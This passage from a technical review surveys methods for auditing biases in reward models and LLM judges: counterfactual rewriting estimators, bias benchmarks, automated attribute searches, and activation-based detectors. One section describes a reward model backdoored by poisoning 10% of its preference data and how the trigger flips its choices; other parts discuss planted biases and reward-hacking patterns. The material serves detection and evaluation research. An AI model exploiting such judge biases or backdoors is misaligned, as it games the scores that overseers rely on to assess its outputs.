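Reading the rewrites reveals other failures. When Reber and colleagues gave GPT-4o a response phrased as a question, it often answered the question instead of rewriting it. They also tried to change the sentiment of responses that had none, and no formula can correct for an attribute that makes no sense for the text. After two rewrites, a neutral question about folding clothes to the same size became one about folding them so that they are "annoyingly the same size".

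### Testing RATE against controlled effects

Reber and colleagues tested the estimator in settings where they had good reason to expect a particular answer. In the film-review test, they put typos into reviews that began with a vowel and left the others unchanged. Typos should affect a reward model's score, but the true effect of an opening vowel should be close to zero. As they raised the share of misspelled words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates of the vowel's effect became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

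For a second test, they treated a small sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of length on its scores. They sampled reviews so that length and positive sentiment were increasingly correlated, from no correlation to every positive review being long and every negative one short. The naive estimate of length's effect rose with the correlation. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed close to zero, although the one from the single rewrite drifted slightly negative.

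The true effect in those two tests is approximately zero, so they show that RATE can avoid false alarms that the simpler methods raise, but not that it recovers the right size for a real bias. A third test comes closer by measuring the effect of helpfulness on a reward model called ArmoRM, which is presumably positive but of unknown size. When helpful answers in the sample became more complex, the naive estimate grew and the rewriting estimates stayed roughly constant. However, an estimator that always reported half the true effect would pass all three tests. Planting a bonus of known size, which takes one line of code, would reveal the error.

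On ordinary reward models, Reber and colleagues found that the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. In one of their examples, a sloppy forum answer about video games scored 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, and when GPT-4o shortened that version again, it still scored 0.147. Comparing the original answer with the longer version gives a length effect of 0.038 points, while comparing the two rewrites, as RATE does, gives 0.007.

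The method is also fairly cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### Spelling noise that looks like bias

Random errors in the pairs may not average out in a larger sample, because surface noise can push a judge's verdicts mostly one way, as Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*. Their judges read responses to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two tired employees "lacked the stamina", and decided whether each response pointed to one person, the other, or neither, rather than scoring its quality. The researchers then added typos or informal spelling to the same 3,822 responses, or removed punctuation, and had the judges decide again.

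With typos in about a quarter of the words, Llama-3.1-8B changed 240 verdicts from neutral to naming a person and only 2 in the other direction. It had given about 2,100 neutral verdicts on the clean text, so roughly 11% of them became apparent findings of bias. Qwen3-8B also clearly shifted toward naming a person, with 112 changes in that direction and 20 in the other. GPT-5.4 made 30 and 24, which is consistent with no shift in either direction. Removing punctuation and capital letters at the same setting had less effect, changing 4.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts in total.

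The 3,822 responses come from only 42 questions, so Ryu and colleagues also counted by question. With all three kinds of noise combined, new findings of bias for the Llama judge outnumbered lost ones on 41 questions and equaled them on the other.

These figures compare each judge with its own earlier verdict, which may have been wrong, so they are not false-positive rates for perturbation tests on length or flattery. Nobody checked by hand that the corrupted responses kept their meaning. The typos also affected people's names, so some changed verdicts may reflect trouble matching a misspelled name to an option. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any detector that uses a small language model to label attributes. If that model mislabels untidy text as flattering, more data will make the detector's wrong answer look more certain without correcting it.

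Auditors can guard against false alarms by running the whole test on attributes that shouldn't matter, as Reber and colleagues did with opening vowels. If 10 out of 50 irrelevant attributes set off alarms, the problem is in the rewriter or the labelling model, and the auditor should fix it before believing an alarm about lists.

### When the longer answer really is better

A longer answer may contain more information, and a confident one may be confident because it is right. So an effect of length is not necessarily a bias, even when it is measured perfectly. Researchers can use the clean sibling as the standard for a planted bias, but for an ordinary judge they have to decide what an unbiased judge would have chosen.

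*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares a judge's verdicts with its own earlier ones. Its test suite, CALM, covers 12 types of bias. For most of them, a program alters an answer or the judge's instructions, for example by having a language model lengthen the answer or add an invented citation. The robustness rate is then the share of verdicts that stay the same, which can be measured without human labels. But if the longer version is better, a good judge should change its verdict, and CALM would count the change as bias. To guard against this, CALM instructs the language model not to change the answer's meaning or correctness.

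*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses human votes instead. For each of five features (length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness), the study took 100 queries and built pairs by RATE's procedure. GPT-4o exaggerated the feature in an answer and then rewrote the result to remove it. Three people compared each pair, and so did four reward models and three prompted judges. The win rate of the exaggerated version is called its skew, and miscalibration is the share of pairs on which a judge disagrees with the human majority:

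$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|m_i - h_i\big|,$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the judge prefers the exaggerated version and $h_i$ is 1 if most people do.

Reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, which seems a mild bias compared with 50%, but people preferred it in only 33.7%. The models favored list structure far more often, in 89.5% of pairs, and people liked it about as much as the models did. Without the human votes, an auditor would have wrongly reported list structure as the more serious bias. The votes also put RATE's small length effects in context, because a judge that barely responds to length can still score long answers too highly if people dislike the padding.

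A judge can also have the same skew as people while making different individual choices. If a judge and a group of people each independently pick the agreeable version half the time, their skews are equal, but they disagree on half the pairs. The reward models chose agreeable answers slightly less often than people did overall, yet still disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of those pairs. For prompted judges, the skew itself differed, at about 75% to 85% compared with about 50% for people.

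Human majorities are an unreliable standard, though. On the length pairs, only 71.9% of individual votes agreed with the majority, even after the researchers dropped ties and three-way splits. The average across the five features was 78%, so the models' average miscalibration of 39.4% should be compared with a human disagreement rate of about 22%, not with zero. For vagueness, the three raters were the researchers themselves.

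The pairs also have flaws. In the study's example for length, the longer answer about exercise adds that sessions should last at least 30 minutes a day, so the two answers differ in content as well as length. The published instruction for removing list structure is a copy of the one for removing agreement with the user. This is probably an error in the appendix, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the structure pairs may not differ in the way intended.

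The study fine-tuned the reward models on examples that penalise each feature, which changed them in a known direction. The skew toward jargon fell by 25.8 percentage points (95% interval 12.5 to 39.1). The skew toward agreement with the user fell by 7.9 points, with an interval from a fall of 22.8 to a rise of 6.9. So a test with about 100 pairs can detect a large change in a judge but not a modest one.

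Zhou and colleagues avoid asking people about the altered text. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs in which people have already marked the better response. For stylistic biases, a language model removes the feature from the better response and adds it to the worse one. A judge that now prefers the worse response has presumably fallen for the feature. The bias sensitivity rate (BSR) is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong:

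$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{verdicts correct before and wrong after}}{\text{verdicts correct before}}.$$

The benchmark covers 12 biases and 18 judges, all from 2025 or earlier. For each judge, the table gives the BSR for three of the biases and for all the biases that apply to that judge, followed by the number of verdicts that changed in each direction.

| Judge | Length | Confident tone | Flattery or agreement | All biases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
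| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 35.3% | 39.7% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 51.2% | 68.4% | 45.4% | 42.4% | 1,251 | 352 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 5.9% | 8.1% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 38.2% | 20.7% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 588 | 161 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 15.5% | 6.3% | 13.7% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 |

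The two reward models in the table were about equally accurate on the unaltered pairs (83.1% and 83.0%), so an ordinary accuracy benchmark would not have distinguished them, but one had twice the other's BSR.

BSR on its own overstates the bias of stable-looking judges, because any rewriting will flip some close verdicts. The last two columns are more informative. The Skywork model lost 288 correct verdicts and gained 243, so its accuracy fell by only about 1.5 percentage points, and a paired significance test gave p = 0.056. Most of its 11.4% BSR could be ordinary instability, although the pooled figures may hide a real bias of one type. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost nine times as many correct verdicts as it gained, which instability can't explain.

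*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* and JudgeBiasBench measured ordinary judges with no planted biases, so their figures are bias rates for those judges, not recall or false-positive rates for the perturbation test.

Confident tone is particularly hard to test this way. Zhou and colleagues make the better response more hesitant and the worse one more certain. If the question has one correct answer, the hesitant correct response is still better, but on open-ended prompts the added hesitancy may make it the worse one. A second language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, therefore rechecks the rewritten pairs and discards those that no longer fit the human label. It removed 149 of the 500 pairs for confident tone and 209 of the 500 for length. If this model is also biased toward a confident tone, it will discard some of the pairs most likely to mislead other judges, and the published rates will be too low.

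Yang and colleagues test for length bias by padding answers with a fixed, innocuous string. This needs no rewriter, and the extra text can't make an answer better. Their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Stock padding is easy to recognise, though, so a judge could learn to ignore it and still give too much credit to an answer that takes three fluent paragraphs where one would do.

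## Searching a reward model for a bias nobody has named

Few auditors would think to check whether a reward model likes triple spaces between words. Skywork-V2-8B does, at least in answers to questions about politics. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found this with a black-box search in which language models propose the attributes as well as test them. (Their early attempts with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into readable features, were less fruitful.)

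Such a search also needs a way to tell a bias from a reasonable preference. Wang and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a reference judge and look for attributes that the reward model favors but the reference judge disfavors.

### From scored answers to a shortlist

The researchers wrote 20 topics by hand, among them Python debugging, medical advice and ideas for TikTok videos, and generated user prompts for each. The search then runs on one topic at a time:

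1. Sample responses from six models, ranging from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen-2.5-72B, and score them with the reward model.
2. Show a language model several responses to the same prompt, sorted by score, and ask which features separate the two ends. The pipeline reverses the scores here, so the model thinks it is describing bad responses. This nudges it toward naming faults.
3. Cluster the proposals to remove duplicates, and start with 64.
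4. Measure the reward model's bias strength for each attribute on a small batch of prompts, using counterfactual pairs. Discard up to 40% of the attributes, starting with those it likes least.
5. Measure how often the reference judge prefers the version with the attribute. Discard up to 30%, starting with those it likes most.
6. Keep the 16 attributes nearest the Pareto frontier. An attribute is on the frontier if no other is both more popular with the reward model and less popular with the judge. If the frontier has fewer than 16, set it aside and take the next frontier from what remains.
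7. Ask a language model for four variations on each survivor, add them to the survivors, and return to step 3.

The search tests 64 new attributes in each of five rounds, 320 in total, and then keeps about 10 per topic for validation.

To see whether the repetition helps, Wang and colleagues ran two other searches with the same total of 320, one with three rounds and one with a single round. They scored each search's results with

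$$\text{DABS} = \sum_i R(A_i)\Big(1-\max_{j<i}\,\langle e_i,e_j\rangle\Big),$$

where the attributes run from strongest to weakest, $R(A_i)$ is the reward model's bias strength for attribute $i$, and $e_i$ is a unit-length vector that represents the meaning of its description. An attribute that resembles a stronger one adds little, so a search can't earn a high score by finding one bias ten times. On the six topics that gave usable results, the five-round search did best overall and the single-round search worst. Each ran only once, so the ranking is tentative.

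### What the search found in Skywork

Seventeen candidates from seven topics reached a final test on held-out data. Three language models (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) each rewrote responses to add the attribute. The table shows six of the candidates, with one figure per rewriter.

| Attribute added | Topic | Change in reward | Judge's win rate | Passed for both models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
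| Triple spaces between words | Politics | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% | Yes |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy beliefs | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 21%, 26%, 17% | Yes |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% | Yes |
| Encouragement to gather evidence | Conspiracy beliefs | 1.73, 2.08, −0.17 | 32%, 55%, 11% | Yes |
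| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% | No |
| Long bullets or paragraphs | TikTok ideas | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% | No |

The preference for triple spaces depends heavily on the topic. When Wang and colleagues tested it on all 20 topics, it ranged from +2.37 for people who wanted a conspiracy theory affirmed to −3.68 for drafts of workplace emails. Thirteen topics had positive values and seven had negative, with a simple average of 0.07. A perturbation test on an even mixture of these prompts would have found almost nothing, even if the auditor had thought to test triple spaces.

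The search can also find a real bias but describe it too narrowly. On questions about made-up events, it proposed two separate attributes, unsourced quotations and claims to have looked the matter up. The researchers then wrote a broader attribute themselves, covering invented details and subtly false information about the event. This raised the reward by 2.52 points, about twice as much as the quotation did, but the judge preferred the invented version in only 16% of pairs.

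### Planting a bias for the search to propose

To estimate recall, Wang and colleagues made two altered copies of an ordinary reward model $R$, one to play the reward model and one to play the reference judge:

$$R_{+}(x,y) = R(x,y) + b\,A(y) + \varepsilon_1, \qquad R_{-}(x,y) = R(x,y) - b\,A(y) + \varepsilon_2.$$

$A(y)$ is 1 if the response has the planted attribute (an affirmative opening, a section header or a list) and 0 otherwise. The terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are Gaussian noise of level $a$, which stands in for all other attributes that affect a score.

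This test covers only the proposal in step 2. A run succeeds if the language model names the planted attribute, even if the later steps would have discarded it. Each success rate comes from 10 runs, so even 8 successes would give a 95% Wilson interval from 49% to 94%. Wang and colleagues plot the rates and draw only qualitative conclusions from them.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues planted the affirmative opening, held the bonus $b$ fixed and varied the noise. The model could still propose relevant attributes when the bonus was very small compared with the noise. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model also proposes attributes that don't separate high scores from low ones. A language model looking for faults in chatbot answers might well mention "Certainly!" whatever the scores are, so the success rate means little without the rate at $b = 0$ for comparison.

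In the other experiment they used combinations of attribute and topic in which the attribute was rare, common or nearly universal among the sampled responses. Success was most frequent in the middle of the range. This makes sense, because the model has to see answers with and without bullets, for example, to notice that bullets go with high scores. If 5% of answers have bullets and the model reads eight answers to a prompt, there is only a 34% chance that any of them has bullets. At 50%, the chance of seeing both kinds is 99%. The topics changed along with the frequencies, though, so they may account for some of the pattern.

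Wang and colleagues conclude that their pipeline probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive bias. The test supports this for formatting habits that are common in the samples, but less so for anything rarer. Triple spaces and four of the other 16 candidates occurred in 0.0% of the sampled responses. The proposal step is unlikely to have found these in the samples, so they probably emerged as variations in later rounds, whose recall nobody has measured. Recall for the whole pipeline could be higher than for the proposal step, because variations can reach a bias that the first proposals missed, or lower, because the filters can remove a correct proposal.

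Running the whole pipeline on planted biases would settle this. It should also cost less than an ordinary search, because an altered reward model would replace Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose verdicts were the main expense in the Skywork runs.

### Why 10 out of 17 is not a false-positive rate

The final test has two protections against false alarms. First, an effect has to appear with at least two of the three rewriters, in case one of them made a mistake. The test therefore uses $2p_2$, where $p_2$ is the middle of the three p-values. Second, a Bonferroni correction multiplies this by 17, and the result has to be below 0.01. Thirteen candidates passed for the reward model's preference, 12 for the judge's dislike, and 10 for both.

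Long bullets in TikTok ideas show why it helps to use three rewriters. One rewriter's pairs gave a bias strength of 6.37, the largest for any candidate, while the others gave 0.27 and 0.99. A study that used only the first rewriter would have reported long bullets in TikTok ideas as the model's strongest bias.

But the test applies the two-out-of-three rule to the reward model and the judge separately. For encouragement to gather evidence, the reward model's preference appeared with the first two rewriters, and the judge's dislike appeared with the first and third. So only one rewriter's pairs show the disagreement the search was meant to find. The same is true of another of the 10, which describes the mistakes that get people caught doing something unethical. The other eight show the disagreement with at least two rewriters.

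Ten of the search's 17 candidates (59%) passed a strict test on fresh data. This is a replication rate. It isn't a false-positive rate, because Skywork is not a clean control. The seven candidates that failed aren't necessarily false positives. For example, "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by almost a point with every rewriter, and failed because the judge showed no preference either way.

The 10 successes are not necessarily true either. The corrections account for chance and for one rewriter's mistakes, but not for an error that all three rewriters share. To save money, the search usually compares a rewritten response with the untouched original, which is the single-rewrite estimate that Reber and colleagues found unreliable. The rewriters were fairly capable models, and some of the text came from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, so they may have improved it in other ways too.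 The instructions did forbid unnecessary changes. GPT-5-mini graded how minimal the changes were and gave full marks to 78% of Claude's rewrites and 86% of those by each of the other two rewriters, one of which was GPT-5-mini itself.

Even a minimal change can mislead when the original answer is very short. In one published pair, the original answer to a believer in chemtrails is "I can't help with that." The rewrite adds a sentence recommending a mental health professional to anyone in distress. A reward model might score the rewrite higher because it rates almost any additional help above a bare refusal. Adding a different harmless sentence to the same refusals would show how much of the effect comes from the advice.

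Running every step of the planted test with $b$ set to zero would give a partial estimate of the false-positive rate. The two copies would then differ only in their noise, so any attribute that raised one copy's score and lowered the other's would be a false alarm. This would miss errors that come from the rewriting, because polished text would raise both copies' scores equally, whereas Skywork and Claude may score polish differently.

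### Biases that the reference judge shares

If the reference judge also favors flattery, the search is likely to discard flattery in step 5. This is a realistic risk, because the prompted judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* chose the agreeable answer far more often than people did. The planted test can't reveal this failure, because it builds a reference that disfavors the planted attribute.

The bulleted-list family has the same problem. If Claude preferred the bulleted version in 55% of pairs, the search could drop lists even though $r_{\text{list}}$ adds 0.5 for them. Wang and colleagues note that any two models can fill the two roles, so an auditor who had the clean sibling $r$ could use it as the reference. The rule would then have to compare the sizes of the two preferences, since $r$ may have no preference about lists, or even a slight one for them.

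Tests of named biases suggest that the search missed some. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, three of them from the Skywork-V2 family. They found continuing problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as biases toward the styles of particular models and toward the order of answers. None of the 10 biases that Wang and colleagues confirmed is specifically about length or a confident tone, though one comes close to flattery, a preference for answers that assure conspiracy believers that their vigilance is responsible skepticism. The search could have missed biases that the reference judge shares. The rewriters' default instructions, to keep length, style and tone roughly the same, could also explain the gap, since they make a preference for longer answers hard to measure.

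### Training a model to propose explanations

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to read two responses to a prompt and list behaviours that might explain why the reward model scored one of them higher. The model first learns from lists written by GPT-4o. The researchers then sample several lists for each pair and check whether adding each behaviour to the lower-scoring response raises its score and whether removing it from the higher-scoring response lowers its score. Behaviours that pass both checks become the preferred examples in a second stage of training, and an equal number that failed become the rejected examples.

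Checking both directions gives some protection against a rewriter that improves all the text it edits. These improvements help a false explanation pass when the rewriter adds the behaviour, but make it harder for the explanation to pass when the rewriter removes the behaviour.

After the second stage, 38% to 48% of proposed behaviours passed both checks, depending on the reward model and the language model used to explain it. For GPT-4o without this training, the figure was 35% to 38%. So most proposals still fail at least one check, and some of the others may pass by chance. If the behaviours had no effect and each rewrite moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of them would pass, assuming that the checks require only a change in the right direction.

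To look for biases, He and colleagues collect explanations from many pairs and keep the behaviours that seem unrelated to response quality. This step needs no fixed reference judge, but somebody still has to decide what counts as quality. The search isn't entirely open-ended, because the training data included two collections chosen to cover patterns of reward hacking.

The three reward models used for these pass rates have no planted biases, so the rates measure how often an explanation correctly predicts a change in score, not recall. An explainer could give five correct reasons for every score and still miss the most important bias.

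### BiasScope and prompted judges

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) validates its findings on questions with objectively correct answers instead of using a reference judge. It counts an attribute as a bias if adding it to the wrong answers makes a judge choose them more often. A reference judge can miss tastes it shares with the judge being tested. This method avoids that problem, but limits validation to subjects such as mathematics, code and factual knowledge.

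The search begins with seven known biases. A "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse answer in each pair to display one of them, and the judge under test picks a winner and explains its choice. When the judge picks the worse answer, it must explain its reasoning again in more depth. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases they suggest, and merges duplicates. It then rewrites the wrong answers in a separate benchmark of about 600 pairs to display each new candidate. If a candidate raises the judge's error rate at all, it joins the list for the next round. The search runs for at most four rounds.

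That rule is very lenient, because a candidate with no real effect will raise the error rate by luck about half the time, even on a larger benchmark. BiasScope accepted between 14 and 48 biases per judge. It accepted the most for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was already close to guessing, since it chose the wrong answer in 48.6% of the original pairs. Lai and colleagues suggest that stronger models have fewer biases to find. But the candidates come from a judge's mistakes, so a judge that makes more mistakes also gives the teacher more to work from.

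Luck can't explain the overall result, though. The accepted biases raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average across seven judges. If rewriting flipped 30% of verdicts at random, keeping only the candidates that raised the error rate would produce an average increase of about 2 points.

Length is a more serious alternative explanation. In a separate check, the rewriting made the worse answers about a third longer and raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to roughly their original length, the error rate was 27.9%. For a Mistral judge, the three figures were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. Most of the increase disappeared after the cut, but they conclude that length isn't the key factor because a small increase remained. The cut may also have removed the sentences that displayed the bias, so this check can't separate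 the two explanations.

Lai and colleagues use "bias injection" to mean altering the responses. The judges they search are ordinary models with no planted bias, so the number of accepted biases doesn't measure recall or the false-positive rate. An auditor could start to measure both by running BiasScope on a judge instructed to prefer bulleted lists, then on the same judge without the instruction.

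## Reading a judge's internals

When a judge processes an answer, each layer produces a vector of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. White-box detectors search these activations for the property that changed the score. This could help answer questions that black-box searches leave open, such as whether BiasScope's rewritten answers misled a judge because they displayed a particular bias or because they were longer.

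A bonus added to the score does not change the judge's activations, so this section uses a bulleted-list variant trained on preference labels altered to favour lists.

### From pairs of answers to a direction

The auditor starts with counterfactual pairs, as in a perturbation test, and records the activations at one layer while the judge processes each version. These are usually the activations at the last token, or an average over the response. The simplest summary of what changed is the mean difference:

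$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[h(x_i, y_i^{A}) - h(x_i, y_i^{\neg A})\Big].$$

If the two versions differ only in bullets, $v$ is the direction in which bullets move the activations. The next step is an intervention called steering. The auditor adds a multiple of $v$ to the activations and lets the remaining layers run as usual:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

If a positive $\alpha$ raises the scores of prose answers and a negative $\alpha$ lowers the scores of bulleted ones, moving along this direction can change the score. The auditor should also try random directions of the same length, because any large enough shift may change the score.

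At the last layer of a reward model, the reward is $r = w^\top h + c$, so steering the final state $h$ by $\alpha v$ changes the reward by $\alpha\, w^\top v$. Suppose bullets shift $h$ by the same $v$ in the clean model and in the variant, but $w^\top v$ is 0.1 in the clean model and 0.6 in the variant. A classifier trained on the activations would recognise bulleted answers equally well in both models, so only the effect on the score would show which one has the planted bias.

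A single direction may mix several properties, so some researchers use a sparse autoencoder instead. It rewrites the activations as a long list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d.$$

The auditor looks for entries of $z$ that differ between the two versions, sets them to zero, and passes the rebuilt activations $\hat h$ to the next layer.

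### A reward model with a planted backdoor

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* studies four reward models, including one in which other researchers had planted a backdoor by poisoning 10% of its preference data. Adding the trigger to the prompt flipped 92.5% of that model's correct choices on a dataset about harmless answers and 96.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers.

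The study compares the trigger with two changes that also flip choices in ordinary reward models. Pattern injection appends a stock warning to the better answer and a stock endorsement to the worse one. In paraphrasing, GPT-4o rewords the parts of both answers that the reward is most sensitive to, stopping as soon as the choice flips.

The detector encodes both answers with a sparse autoencoder of 16,384 features, averages each feature over each answer, and takes the absolute difference between the two averages. A small neural network then classifies the pair as ordinary or flipped. The researchers trained a separate network for each kind of change on 70% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. They report accuracy and AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random flipped pair higher than a random ordinary one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

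These are the results for the poisoned model on the harmlessness data. The last two columns show how many flipped choices became correct again when the researchers suppressed 200 features.

| Change | AUC, raw activations | AUC, sparse features | Accuracy, sparse features | Corrected, selected features | Corrected, random features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoor trigger | 0.61 | 0.98 | 92.7% | 95.1% | 14.1% |
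| Injected phrases | 0.85 | 1.00 | 98.2% | 50.4% | 27.0% |
| Paraphrase | 0.54 | 0.99 | 92.7% | 35.4% | 34.8% |

The advantage of sparse features may be exaggerated. Another baseline, which used the main components of the raw activations, had an AUC of 0.33 on the trigger, much worse than guessing. One possible cause is the random split between training and test data, which can put a triggered pair in the test set and its nearly identical ordinary twin in the training set. A classifier that memorises the twin will then mislabel the triggered pair. This problem could also lower the other raw-activation scores. On TruthfulQA, raw activations detected the trigger with an AUC of 0.96.

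The study gives no recall or false-positive rate. If half the test pairs contained the trigger, an accuracy of 92.7% would fit anything from 85% recall with no false positives to 100% recall with a 15% false-positive rate.

These figures also measure detection on pairs of answers, whereas an auditor usually wants to know whether the model has a backdoor. The detector learns from examples that contain the trigger, but an auditor who already knows the trigger can expose the backdoor from outputs alone, by scoring a few pairs with and without it. A white-box detector would add more if it could find an unknown trigger, which this design doesn't test. The design also lacks a matching model trained without the backdoor. An odd word in the prompt may shift the activations of any reward model, so the detector might do just as well on a model without a backdoor.

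The paraphrase results have a similar weakness. The detector's AUC was at least 0.98 on the harmlessness data in all four reward models, but it only had to distinguish text reworded by GPT-4o from untouched originals, so it may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's rewording. Accuracy on one Skywork model fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases. GPT-4o's rewording failed to flip about 1,200 of the poisoned model's 1,700 correct choices, and these failures would have been a better comparison group. A detector that could separate them from the successes would have found something about the flip itself.

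With new injected phrases, the detector's accuracy on the same Skywork model fell from 93.9% to 83.1%, but its AUC fell only from 0.984 to 0.975. The detector still ranked the pairs well, but the old threshold no longer separated them as accurately.

Suppression gives stronger evidence about the backdoor than classification does. The researchers selected the 200 features whose average activation the trigger raised most. Suppressing them corrected 95.1% of the flipped choices, compared with 14.1% for random features, so the selected features probably carry much of the backdoor's effect. For paraphrases, suppressing the selected features worked no better than suppressing random ones, even though the detector recognised paraphrases almost perfectly. Both corrected about a third of the choices, probably because the rewording had stopped as soon as a choice flipped, leaving the two scores so close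 that almost any disturbance could reverse some choices.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, also alter preference data, but they don't measure detection. They train reward models on about 102,000 safety-related pairs and find sparse features that differ between chosen and rejected answers. They keep 32 features that GPT-4o gives the highest rating for relevance to safety, and use them to score how much safer the chosen answer in each pair looks. Then they flip the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, or discard the lowest-scoring ones, and retrain the reward model. Flipping a small share of labels greatly reduces the model's score on a safety benchmark but hardly changes its score on chat.

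This suggests that the features identify training pairs that matter for safety. But using the same features to find the flipped labels would be too easy a test, because swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the sign of a pair's score, which would move pairs from the top of the ranking to the bottom. A fair test would select the labels to flip in some other way, as Min and colleagues did when they favoured long or sycophantic answers.

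### Predicting when a judge will mark an answer down

*Inside the Unfair Judge* studies biases that nobody planted. Seven ordinary judges scored answers to 4,500 questions from 1 to 10, with and without cues that shouldn't affect the score. The cues concern the model that supposedly wrote the answer, the answer's length, other reviewers' opinions, citations, tone, claims of careful revision, and the author's social identity. Each cue has a favourable and an unfavourable version.

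The unfavourable cues lowered every judge's average score, with drops ranging from 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 (Qwen3-14B). The type of cue mattered a lot. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, a note about other reviewers' poor opinion lowered the score by 1.56 points on average, while an emotional tone lowered it by only 0.07. For the six types of cue the researchers checked, human raters found the answers about equally good with and without the cues.

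The researchers then examined the activations of three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. They used six methods to calculate directions from pairs in which the cue had changed the score by at least two points. Three of the methods summarise the differences within pairs, like the mean difference above, and three find a boundary between ordinary and biased activations. Directions from the same group of methods were nearly parallel (cosine similarity of at least 0.91), while those from different groups were less similar (0.55 to 0.65). The direction an auditor tests by steering therefore depends on the method they choose.

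In the steering tests, adding a direction to the judge's activations for an ordinary answer lowered that answer's score. Subtracting the same direction from the activations for an answer with the cue brought its score back close to normal. Random directions of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect.

The researchers also steered with the direction for a different cue. This had 40% to 50% of the matching direction's effect, but 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of a random direction. So the directions are partly specific to a cue and partly shared. The shared part might represent a low score in general, since the researchers had selected pairs whose scores changed. A successful steering test with the citation direction therefore doesn't prove that the judge is biased about citations. The researchers claim only that the directions are sufficient to change scores, and leave open whether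 judges normally use them.

The study also tries to predict individual scores. Recognising that an answer contains an unfavourable cue is easy (AUC about 0.97), but many cues leave the score unchanged, so it is more useful to predict whether the judge will lower its score by at least one point. A logistic regression on the activations' projections onto the bias directions predicted this with an AUC of 0.85 on familiar benchmarks and 0.82 on three left out of training. A more complex model with more features did better on the familiar benchmarks (0.93) but worse on the new ones (0.75).

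A language model given only the text had an AUC of about 0.63. But this was a weak baseline, because it had no training examples, whereas the regression learned from the judge's earlier scores. Since some cues lower scores much more than others, a trained text classifier could probably beat chance just by learning which type of cue was present. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 0.82 depends on access to the activations.

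The 0.82 figure describes predictions about single answers from a judge, not recovery of planted biases. The researchers had already measured that judge's reactions to these cues. The three benchmarks were new, but the seven types of cue were the same as in training, so the result doesn't show whether the method would notice an unknown preference.

### When a feature tracks something else

White-box detectors can find a real difference but misidentify it. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried to find features of good reasoning. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a Llama model's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions. The two groups formed neat clusters when plotted using only the features that individually separated them. The silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping groups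 and near 1 for well-separated ones, was 0.79 with those features and 0.005 with all 16,384.

Their controls undermine the idea that these are features of reasoning:

- A simple classifier based on words and phrases separated the groups with an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out text.
- Three structural cues (length, a completed reasoning section and a boxed final answer) gave an AUC of 0.70. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones.
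- A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't separate the groups. Its silhouette score was only 0.02, even after the researchers picked the 50 features that differed most.

Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether a solution is complete. The 0.79 is also inflated because they selected the features using the same solutions they used to calculate it. With 16,384 features, separate tests at the 5% level would flag about 800 by chance.

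Their study uses a language model's activations on rewarded text, not a judge's own, and each result comes from a single run. But an audit of a judge can go wrong in the same way. If the flattering answers in a set of pairs are also longer, a feature that seems to represent flattery may represent length. Training a text classifier on the same pairs is a check that takes little compute. If the classifier separates the pairs as well as the feature does, the activations have added nothing to the diagnosis.

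*Preference Instability* compares its sparse features only with other methods that use the activations. A plain text search would find every trigger and every phrase from the known templates, so the high AUCs for those two changes don't show that looking inside the model helps.

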